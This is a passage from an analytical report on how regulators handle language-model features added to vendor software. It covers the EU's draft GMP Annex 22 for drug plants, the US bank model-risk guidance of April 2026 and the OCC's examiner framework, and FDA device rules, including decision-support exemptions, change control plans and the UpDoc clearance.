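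The case the vendor has in mind, in which staff see a proposed class and then confirm or change it, is harder. The draft's structure suggests that this use can still be critical. The draft covers only critical applications, yet it includes rules for models that only inform a person's decision, and those rules would rarely apply if a person's signature always made the use non-critical. The vendor can argue that the tool has no direct impact because a person decides. A cautious plant would treat the feature as critical and keep it switched off, but another plant could defend a different view because the draft never explains what "direct" means.

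The plant could make a stronger case for non-critical use by arranging the work so that the model's errors cannot release a batch. Quality staff would choose the class from the operator's description and save it before seeing the tool's proposal. If they chose "not critical" and the tool proposed "critical", a second person would review the choice. The tool could never lower a class, so a wrong proposal would only take up some staff time. The plant would still name qualified staff as responsible for the output, train them, write the arrangement into the intended use and log each disagreement. This arrangement would save no labour, because the tool would only be a second check to catch what tired staff miss, which may not be the use the vendor advertised.

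The summary raises a different problem, because it becomes part of a regulated record and "data integrity" is on the draft's list. If any text that a model writes into such a record directly affects data integrity, the exclusion covers most of the drafting tools that vendors now sell to drug makers. That reading would rule out uses that industry considers modest. IFPMA's examples include proposing content for reports and making quality reporting more readable, always in support of trained staff. The plant is in a reasonable position with its existing restrictions on the summary, since staff have already chosen the class and the investigator still reads the original description.

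None of this binds the plant yet, even for products it sells in Europe. No comparable exclusion exists, even in draft, for products it sells in the United States. There, section 211.68 and the quality unit's duty to review already apply to both outputs, however the plant labels them.

### The dispute over the exclusion

The regulators base their case on how language models fail. In the talk that McGhee summarises, Alstrup described models that give wrong information confidently because training rewards an answer over "I don't know". The working group was debating whether to keep the ban, allow critical use with human oversight, or allow it with technical guardrails that block or flag bad output. Alstrup was wary of relying on human oversight because reviewers tend to become less vigilant when a tool is usually right.

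A flat exclusion is also practical, because an inspector with two days at a plant can apply it. IFPMA itself worries that inspectors short of time may misunderstand AI, and calls for comprehensive training. If the regulators only deleted the exclusion, a hosted language model would still struggle to meet the clauses on independent data, explainability, confidence and change control, so the drafters would have to rewrite those too.

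Industry's main objection is that the draft sorts uses into two categories, although risk varies by degree. ISPE pointed out that ICH Q9(R1), the international guideline on quality risk management, rejects such binary thinking, and that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) led its revision. Related international guidance already sorts models into three levels by their impact on product quality. ISPE also complained that nobody had defined "critical" precisely, so companies might apply the restriction far more widely than the drafters meant. It asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses wherever a plant can justify them by science and risk management.

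IFPMA adds that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people. It suggests measuring human performance first and then holding the AI to the same standard. This is reasonable, and the "No decrease" clause in effect already does this for the models the draft allows. Industry is less convincing on how to measure generated text. ISPE proposed, among other measures, scoring outputs for relevance and coherence. A summary that correctly reports that a cold room became too warm, but omits for how long, would score well on both.

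The EMA counted about 1,300 comments on the annex, according to its notes of a 4 February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). McGhee reports 5,600, which may be the total for all three texts in the consultation. At the meeting, trade associations asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under "a robust risk-based framework", and the regulators replied that they had no position yet. By May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, had told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would consider changing the test. Instead of asking whether a model is deterministic, they might ask how it affects quality and patients and how a plant can reduce the risk.

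The agency then held a two-day workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafting group on 1 July. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. It also asked two questions that closely match the plant's position, about the risks when guardrails are outside the manufacturer's direct control and about how a manufacturer can keep track of changes in a cloud supply chain.

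EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry associations, although the agency had also invited academics and other regulators, so the evidence it received may over-represent industry's views. The agency promised a report of the experts' input but had not published one by early November, the date of the latest account of the draft's status.

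Drapeau expects the ban to soften but thinks this will change less than people suppose, because a named person will still have to answer for each decision. He proposes that plants qualify reviewers for one tool, in one version, for one use. After a material update from the vendor, a plant would then need to requalify its reviewers as well as retest the tool. This is demanding for a tool that changes every few weeks, but it follows from the draft's idea that the reviewer is part of the process.

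McGhee reports that the working group has considered softening the rule by replacing "critical" with a test of high impact and low detectability. If the plant's classifier wrongly labels something "critical", someone investigates and soon finds the mistake, but a wrong "not critical" may never come to light. Under the new wording, the classifier would probably need the annex's strongest safeguards, and might still be excluded.

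### Where the two annexes stand

As of early December 2026, the 2011 text of Annex 11 still applies and Annex 22 is still a draft. Pharmaceutical Online confirmed Annex 22's draft status on 4 November. The inspectors' group is due to give the European Commission a final text by the end of the year, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, GMP Compliance's summary of the group's work plan. The Commission must then publish it, and normally allows some months before a new annex takes effect. It published the current Annex 11 in January 2011, and plants had to follow it from the end of June.

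The revised Annex 11 is further behind. According to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, by April 2026 the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments on it but had not yet reviewed them in detail. GMP Compliance does not include it among the texts it lists for completion this year. This could cause a small practical problem, because the "No decrease" clause in draft Annex 22 refers to clause 2.7 of Annex 11, which exists only in the unfinished revision.

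## Banking: model risk guidance that leaves generative AI out

European medicines regulators proposed keeping language models out of critical work, whereas US bank supervisors excluded them from the guidance on validating models. A US bank may therefore use a language model in an important process, but the main supervisory text on model validation does not cover such models.

### What banks had to do before April 2026

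The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued the earlier guidance in April 2011, known as SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to validate each model before use, to have people independent of its developers do most of the validation, and to review every model at least once a year.

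The same principles applied to models bought from vendors. A bank was supposed to obtain evidence of the product's design, its test results and its limitations. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank had to rely more on comparing the model's output with what happened afterwards. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

Banks were expected to revalidate a model after a material change. If a vendor replaced the formula behind a credit score in a routine release, the bank's validators were supposed to examine the score again, even if loan officers saw the same screen.

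SR 11-7 was formally only guidance. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

### The replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and issued shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The OCC also withdrew its examiner handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

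The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce quantitative estimates from input data. The word "complex" is new. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a set amount is therefore not a model. If the vendor replaces that rule with a trained statistical classifier, the function comes into scope. If the vendor later replaces the classifier with a language model, the function goes out of scope again, even though it is now harder to test.

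The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism simply for not following it. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

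**Vendor products.** The agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a vendor's model, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring whether it stays accurate and fit for purpose. The bank may use outside parties to validate it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as streamlined. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, listed what a vendor should provide, which banks could cite in negotiations.

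The 2011 text called for banks to validate material changes. Under the new text, the frequency and scope of changes are among the factors that determine when and how a bank validates a model. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely. This exception could help a bank whose vendor has switched on a new scoring model overnight. However, the agencies' example is the bank's own business need, and a vendor's schedule is a weaker justification.

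Footnote 3 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that takes actions on its own) from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI stay in scope. Under the footnote, banks' own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

Even without the footnote, a tool that only writes text might not have met the guidance's definition of a model, because text is not a quantitative estimate. The exclusion matters more when a language model produces a number or a category, such as a risk rating for a new client, because the tool could otherwise meet the definition.

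The agencies also announced that they would "in the near future" ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May 2026, the law firm Goodwin still described that request as forthcoming in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, submitted comments on AI in August, but it was answering a separate request from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee.

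### What still applies to an excluded tool

Bank supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices whatever technology is involved, but it is less clear how often they will do so over a language model. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and that limit how far back examiners can look (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners may never see a summarising tool that misleads a few investigators as a material financial risk. In October the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

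**Third-party risk.** In June 2023 the three agencies issued joint guidance on dealing with outside companies. It covers planning, choosing a vendor, the contract, monitoring and termination. The agencies expect more care where the vendor supports a critical activity, and the bank stays as responsible as if it did the work itself. For a vendor that adds a language model, the contract and monitoring matter most. The contract can require notice of significant changes and of new subcontractors, such as a model developer, and monitoring gives the bank a reason to ask for test results each time. But the guidance covers supplier management, not how many case summaries to test. Regulators proposed a replacement in September 2026 and extended the comment period, so contracts signed in early December 2026 still fall under the 2023 text.

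The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. If a conventional model rejects an applicant because of high existing debts, and a newly added language model drafts a letter that cites low income instead, the letter breaks the law, however well written it is. To catch such errors, the bank would have to compare a sample of letters with the factors that drove each decision. Better Markets wants regulators to enforce this duty and to reject the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. It also argues that comparing lending outcomes across groups is often the only way to detect discrimination by AI, and that executive action is already weakening this method.

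Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to run a compliance programme with independent testing and to report suspicious activity to the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting it. Banks must also keep the existence of a report secret and retain the supporting documents for five years. These duties apply whether a person or a machine drafted the report.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

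On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that its examiners can use when they look at a bank's AI. It takes the term "super intelligence" (SI) from an executive order published on 2 October. The term covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic SI because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers conventional models. It plans to update the framework regularly.

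The framework creates no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own SI, as Newsroom America reported in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible compliance officer will still read it as a list of things examiners might ask about. The law firm Morrison Foerster makes much the same point in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

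Under the framework, a bank may assign each use to a risk tier based on what a failure would do, how much authority the system has to act, and how closely people oversee it. These factors count for more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Higher-consequence uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The tiering method is illustrative, so two banks could put the same vendor feature in different tiers.

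Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may reassess the risk and write down what the system is for, what it must not do, which data it can reach and when a person has to step in. In its part on privacy, Morrison Foerster reports that a change of model, provider, data or purpose triggers a fresh look. A bank could adopt those four triggers for its whole change procedure, but they would miss an update that rewrites only the vendor's standing instructions to the model.

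**Non-determinism.** The OCC suggests that some principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for SI. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to a system's non-determinism, its rate of change, and its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. Monitoring may account for how much variation the bank expects and cover rare failures as well as average performance. The point about rare failures is more useful, because a narrative writer with a high average score could still omit an unusual laundering pattern most of the times it occurs. Similarly, the drug plant's classifier could be more accurate than the staff overall but miss more of the critical deviations.

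The appropriate amount and frequency of testing, and who should do it, may depend on how material the use is. The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under the heading "Assurance", which covers evidence that controls keep working. This suggests that an examiner may ask a bank with a hosted tool what evidence the vendor has provided recently, as well as what the vendor promised when the bank signed the contract.

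OCC examiners do not examine banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. These banks can use the framework's ideas, but their own examiners may ask other questions.

### A money-laundering tool with a new writer

A hypothetical national bank with $60 billion in assets uses a vendor's tool to find possible money laundering. Fixed rules pick out transactions and create alerts. A statistical model scores each alert from 0 to 100, and investigators start with the highest. For each case, an investigator writes a narrative and decides whether to report the customer. The vendor's next release adds a language model that drafts the narrative from the account history.

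| Part of the tool | April 2026 model guidance | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that create alerts | Outside, as rule-based software | Anti-money-laundering law, third-party guidance |
| Statistical score | Inside, with validation and monitoring | Anti-money-laundering law, third-party guidance |
| Language model that drafts the narrative | Outside under footnote 3, so the bank sets its own controls | Anti-money-laundering law, third-party guidance, the OCC's framework as a guide to examiners' questions |
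| Agent that closes alerts, if a later release adds one | Outside under footnote 3 | The same, with more concern from examiners because the tool acts by itself |

Adding generative AI does not put the whole tool outside the guidance, even though the release notes describe one product. The footnote excludes generative and agentic models, and the scoring model is neither. It is also likely to rank as material, because the agencies generally regard models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier. So the bank should ask the vendor whether the release changed the scoring model, and rerun its checks if it did.

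Suppose a customer made nine cash deposits of $9,500 in three weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to avoid such a report is a crime. The draft narrative mentions "several cash deposits totalling $85,500". The total is correct, but the draft omits the reason for suspicion, which is that every deposit was just under the limit. An investigator who reads only the draft may close the case. If the investigator does file a report, the police receive a description that leaves out this pattern. In either case the bank is responsible under anti-money-laundering law, and the model guidance's exclusion of generative AI is no defence.

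The bank also has to find out where the drafts go. A draft that explains why the bank is reporting a customer reveals that a report exists, which the bank must keep secret. If the vendor sends the case file to a model developer's servers, the bank needs to know who can read it there, how long the developer keeps it, and whether the contracts at every step protect it.

The language model's drafts can also distort the evidence used to validate the existing score. Validators check the score by comparing it with investigators' decisions. Suppose investigators used to report 30 of every 100 alerts that scored above 80, and three months after the release they report only 20. The score may have become less accurate, customers may have changed their behaviour, or tidy drafts may have made investigators readier to close cases. The bank can separate these explanations by having investigators handle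 a random share of alerts without seeing a draft. If they still report 30 in 100 of those, the drafts are the likely cause. A bank that took the exclusion to mean it could ignore the language model would struggle to validate the score, which it is still expected to do.

The boundary is less clear if the vendor uses a language model to read the free text on wire transfers and passes the result to the score, a case the agencies did not address. Since they treat the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, the cautious reading is that the score stays in scope and the validators have to test the language model's output as an input. A fixed rule that closes every alert with a score below 15 is a use of the score, so the validators should examine it too. If an agent of the kind Nasdaq Verafin was planning in June reads the case and closes it, the footnote applies, although the alert is closed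 either way.

### Whether the exclusion frees banks to proceed

The revised guidance arguably does not require banks to revalidate software when a vendor adds a language model. The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance and made the guidance unenforceable, and the OCC followed it with a framework that places no requirements on banks. The exclusion also removed an obstacle. The American Banker piece argues that applying the old framework rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. For example, a validator who had to review the theory behind a model could do little with a language model whose developer shares neither the training data nor the weights. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, called the revision "necessary, practical and actionable", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

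But the same footnote tells banks to control excluded tools through their own risk management, and the agencies kept the power to act on unsafe practices. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks even if regulators think the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. According to the American Banker piece, examiners will probably keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI and who challenges the results. The piece supports removing a framework that did not fit but criticises the OCC for leaving a gap. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

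The text favours the view that banks must still validate these tools. They may now validate a narrative writer by a method that suits generated text, but nobody has told them they can skip validation. Without a described method, however, banks can easily do it badly, and the narrower examination standards make it less likely that anyone will notice. Better Markets argues that excluding generative AI leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems without a rulebook, and it wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion.

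Better Markets also finds the OCC's framework too weak, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It objects that the framework does not address applicants whom a model rejects without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers bear ultimate responsibility, and is inconsistent about whether AI is its own risk category. The complaint about boards is partly fair. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework does discuss boards, but only as bodies that "may" set a risk appetite and name accountable executives. That passage is also hard to reconcile with the OCC's statement that banks need not define a separate SI risk appetite.

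Under SR 11-7, a material change to a model triggered validation, and many banks copied that trigger and the definition of a model into their procedures. If such a bank updates its policy to match the 2026 definition, the narrative writer may drop off the model inventory. A vendor update could then go unvalidated, because the vendor management team will see an existing supplier with an existing contract and the IT department will see a routine release. The bank can prevent this by keeping one inventory of all tools that influence regulated decisions, with a column for whether the model guidance applies, and by writing its own trigger for excluded tools. That trigger would require a documented decision about retesting whenever a tool gets a new model version, new standing instructions, a new data source or a new permission to act.

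### Small banks and their core-system vendors

Most small US banks rent their core system, the software that keeps deposit and loan accounts, from one of a few large vendors. When one of these vendors adds a language model, hundreds of banks may get it in the same release, and few of them employ anyone who validates models.

Regulators officially expect little of community banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion mark. The OCC says the April guidance applies to all community banks, subject to its stated limits, and had already clarified in 2025 that they need not validate models every year. Its examiners are supposed to fit their questions about SI to the bank's size and complexity. But a bank with $400 million in assets must still give accurate reasons for refusing a loan and report suspicious customers, just as the largest banks do.

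A small bank also has little power to make its vendor answer questions. Under the 2023 third-party guidance, a bank that cannot negotiate the terms it wants should understand what it is missing and decide whether it can accept the risk. Banks may also share the work of checking a common vendor. Ten banks on the same core system could each test 30 of their own cases and pool the 300 results, and they would learn far more about the language model than any one bank could alone. Each bank would still have to review its own 30 results separately, because products, abbreviations and settings differ between banks.

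Industry groups want vendors to carry more of the burden. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association has asked regulators to examine more service providers, make core providers' performance more transparent, and support common standards for checking vendors. In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) proposed supporting certification schemes and, in the longer term, using the Bank Service Company Act to hold vendors accountable. That law already lets federal regulators examine work a vendor does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. Such examinations would suit this problem well, since one team could examine a model that hundreds of banks depend on. The results would help less if they stayed confidential, and the trade groups list confidential supervisory information among the obstacles.

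A certificate can show that a vendor tests its releases properly, but it becomes less informative with each later change to the model, and the certifier does not know how a particular bank uses the output.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors have kept language models under their general model risk rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to UK banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so the drafted case narrative could well be in scope. Banks must satisfy themselves that vendors' models meet the same standards as in-house models, and must validate their own use of the vendors' models.

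Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods. The guideline applies to federally regulated institutions of every size, in proportion to risk, and covers models from outside suppliers.

Neither text solves the technical problem, since a validator in London has no better access to the model developer's training data than one in New York. A British bank in scope of SS1/23 starts with a rule that probably covers the narrative writer and works out how to test it, while an American bank must first make its own rule that the tool needs validating. A group with a large UK subsidiary may find it simplest to validate the tool once to the British standard and use the evidence in both countries, after checking the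 tool against American cases and reporting rules.

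## Clinical software: device changes and tools outside device law

A hospital first needs to settle whether a new feature makes the tool, or part of it, a medical device. Device law is binding, unlike the guidance for banks. If the feature is a device, its manufacturer often needs clearance or a certificate before selling it. Otherwise, the hospital has to check the feature itself.

### The American exemption for decision support

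In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the US definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), they include electronic patient records and software for running a health facility. The Act also excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about a patient's care. These exclusions apply to each function separately, so a records system can contain one device function alongside dozens of non-device functions.

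The current guidance on the test is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. To be exempt, a function must meet four conditions set by the Act:

1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
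3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA does not think a function can meet the last condition if it supports time-critical decisions, because the clinician would have no time for review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

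The FDA has relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such a function still fails the test and is legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions. A hospital that relies on this policy runs the risk that the FDA will withdraw it, which would not require a change in the law.

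The table applies the guidance to features that a vendor might add to a records system.

| New feature | Likely US status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the chart for a doctor | Outside device law | The doctor can check the summary against the chart |
| Lists treatments for heart failure, with the guideline | Outside device law | The doctor sees several options and their basis |
| Suggests one antibiotic for the doctor to consider | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce | Only one option is appropriate, and the doctor decides |
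| Warns a nurse of possible sepsis | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Reads an X-ray and drafts the report | Device | It analyses an image |
| Tells a patient how to adjust a medicine | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The review condition is the hardest one for language models to meet. The FDA recommends that the vendor describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on, and how well it did in validation. It also recommends that the output show which patient facts mattered and which were missing. A tool that finds the relevant guideline and shows the passage beside its suggestion can probably meet these recommendations, but one that answers from what its model learned in training probably cannot, because nobody can trace the answer to a source. A vendor could change the first kind of tool into the second by rewriting the model's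 standing instructions.

Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, so vendors have to reason from examples that the FDA wrote mostly with conventional software in mind. One example resembles a common use of language models. The relaxed policy covers a function that drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings, provided a clinician reviews and finalises the text. The policy does not cover the function if it analyses the image itself or uses information that cannot be traced to accepted sources.

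### The European and British tests

EU device law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Under the EU's guidance, MDCG 2019-11, software that only stores or transmits data, or runs a simple search, is not a device.

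In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it checks a doctor's planned prescription against the patient's data for contraindications and interactions. The court was applying the older directive, but the current regulation defines a device similarly. The FDA, however, lists very similar software among its examples of functions that are not devices. The EU regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent certifier, called a notified body, has to assess it.

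Whether software is a medical device under British law also depends on the manufacturer's intended medical purpose. In April 2025 NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Under the guidance, simple transcription is probably outside device law, but a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to qualify as a device. The same scribe could therefore be an ordinary documentation feature in the United States and a medical device in England.

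In all these places the vendor writes the statement of intended use, so the hospital should ask for one for each function. It should be somewhat suspicious of a label such as "for documentation only" if the drafts contain a suggested diagnosis. The hospital should also ask the vendor to report any change in its view of whether a function is a device, since a tool can become a device in the same release that adds a model.

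### Changing a device that is already on the market

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In a clearance letter of 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) restated the legal rule for later changes, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3). The manufacturer must make a new submission before selling a device with a major change to its intended use, or with any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer reviews, approves and documents smaller changes itself.

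If the vendor of a cleared insulin dose calculator corrects a spelling mistake in the help text, it only needs to record the change. If it replaces the dose formula with a language model, it needs a new submission. An update that keeps the formula but uses a model to transcribe the patient's glucose reading from speech is harder to classify, because a misheard number could still lead to a wrong dose.

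A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer settle such questions before the change. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the current guidance on them for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but non-binding. The FDA recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
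- a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and expects hospitals to buy two new models of scanner. In the description, the manufacturer would state that it plans to retrain the program on images from those scanners. In the protocol, it would specify which new images it will collect, how it will keep the test images separate from the training images, and what share of tumours the retrained program must find before release. In the impact assessment, it would address the risk that the program improves on the new scanners but gets worse on the old ones, and it would then add a test on the old scanners to the protocol.

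The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a competitor that claims equivalence to the device must compare its product with the version that existed before the planned changes, until the FDA clears a later version.

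Few manufacturers use these plans. In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, summarised by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Dabek and colleagues searched FDA databases and found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The researchers called the low number a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers were still unidentified. Use may be growing, though. The consultancy Innolitics counted plans in 30 of the 295 clearances in 2025, about 10%, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026). Some manufacturers may not have a plan because they do not intend to change their models.

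In the study, 70% of devices with a notification plan used changes to the labelling or the instructions for use, and only 18% used release notes. A hospital that watches only release notes could easily miss a change that the FDA had authorised in advance.

### The first cleared device built on a language model

The best candidate for the first such device is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December. The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described UpDoc as the first cleared device to use language models that talk to patients.

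That description comes from the company. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" that collects data by voice or text, and a separate clinical service. On 10 June 2026, two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In September, MedTech Dive still reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". These accounts are consistent if the conversation counts as an interface to the regulated function rather than part of it. Even so, a hospital cannot rely on the public record to find out whether a device contains a language model, and has to ask the manufacturer.

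The app's design explains how it got through a process meant for products that resemble older ones. A doctor sets the insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms to the app, which computes the next dose from the doctor's rule. If the patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin calculator with no conversational part, and found the two substantially equivalent.

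UpDoc ran no clinical study for the application and relied on software testing, cybersecurity testing and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The public documents contain no figure for how often the conversational part records a number wrongly. This matters to hospitals such as Cleveland Clinic, whose chief digital officer called the clearance an important factor in its decision to try the app, according to IntuitionLabs. The clearance gives a hospital some information about the dosing, but to assess the conversation, the hospital would have to ask for test results or collect its own.

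The change plan covers five kinds of modification. (The FDA's summary mentions six but lists five, and the company's own summary counts five.)

- new default settings and clinical definitions, such as the target range for glucose
- new insulin products
- more dosing options, such as support for counting carbohydrates
- changes to the interface, including new languages
- new ways of entering data

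Every modification must pass all of the automated tests, a requirement UpDoc can set because the tests check the dose and the data. Under the plan, the dosing logic must stay deterministic, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. If a patient says her glucose is 115, it makes no difference how the app phrases its reply, as long as it stores 115. Vendors of other tools can copy this approach wherever a model's output becomes a value that someone can check.

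Neither public summary lists a change of language model among the planned modifications. IntuitionLabs cites trade reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several outside models, including GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud. As far as the public record shows, whenever a developer retires one of these models, UpDoc would have to decide under the ordinary rule whether the replacement could significantly affect safety. The plan also allows UpDoc to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and how well it works in each would depend heavily on how well the model understands that language.

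### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency's page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. A manufacturer cannot cite it as a rule, but it is the best indication of what the agency may ask for later.

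The FDA's discussion paper rates each function's risk on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit is high risk, although the software only provides information. A system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

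The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. Functions for patients may count as riskier because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general facts and end with instructions.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the framework does not help a vendor decide whether a function is a device, which is what many vendors most need to know. It is also unclear how the framework's two axes relate to the existing device classes, or what evidence each part of the grid would require.

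The FDA is considering an approach based on how medicine assesses its own staff, because a model can't be tested on every possible question any more than a doctor can be tested on every possible case. The manufacturer would first run a large set of tests on the finished device, as configured for use. Results for the underlying model alone would not be enough. The tests could cover ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, signals uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when a tester repeats or rephrases a question. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would sending too few.

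The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The options range from running the device on past patients' records to a prospective clinical study, which the FDA would not require in every case. One option between them is shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Hospitals can also use shadow deployment for tools outside device law.

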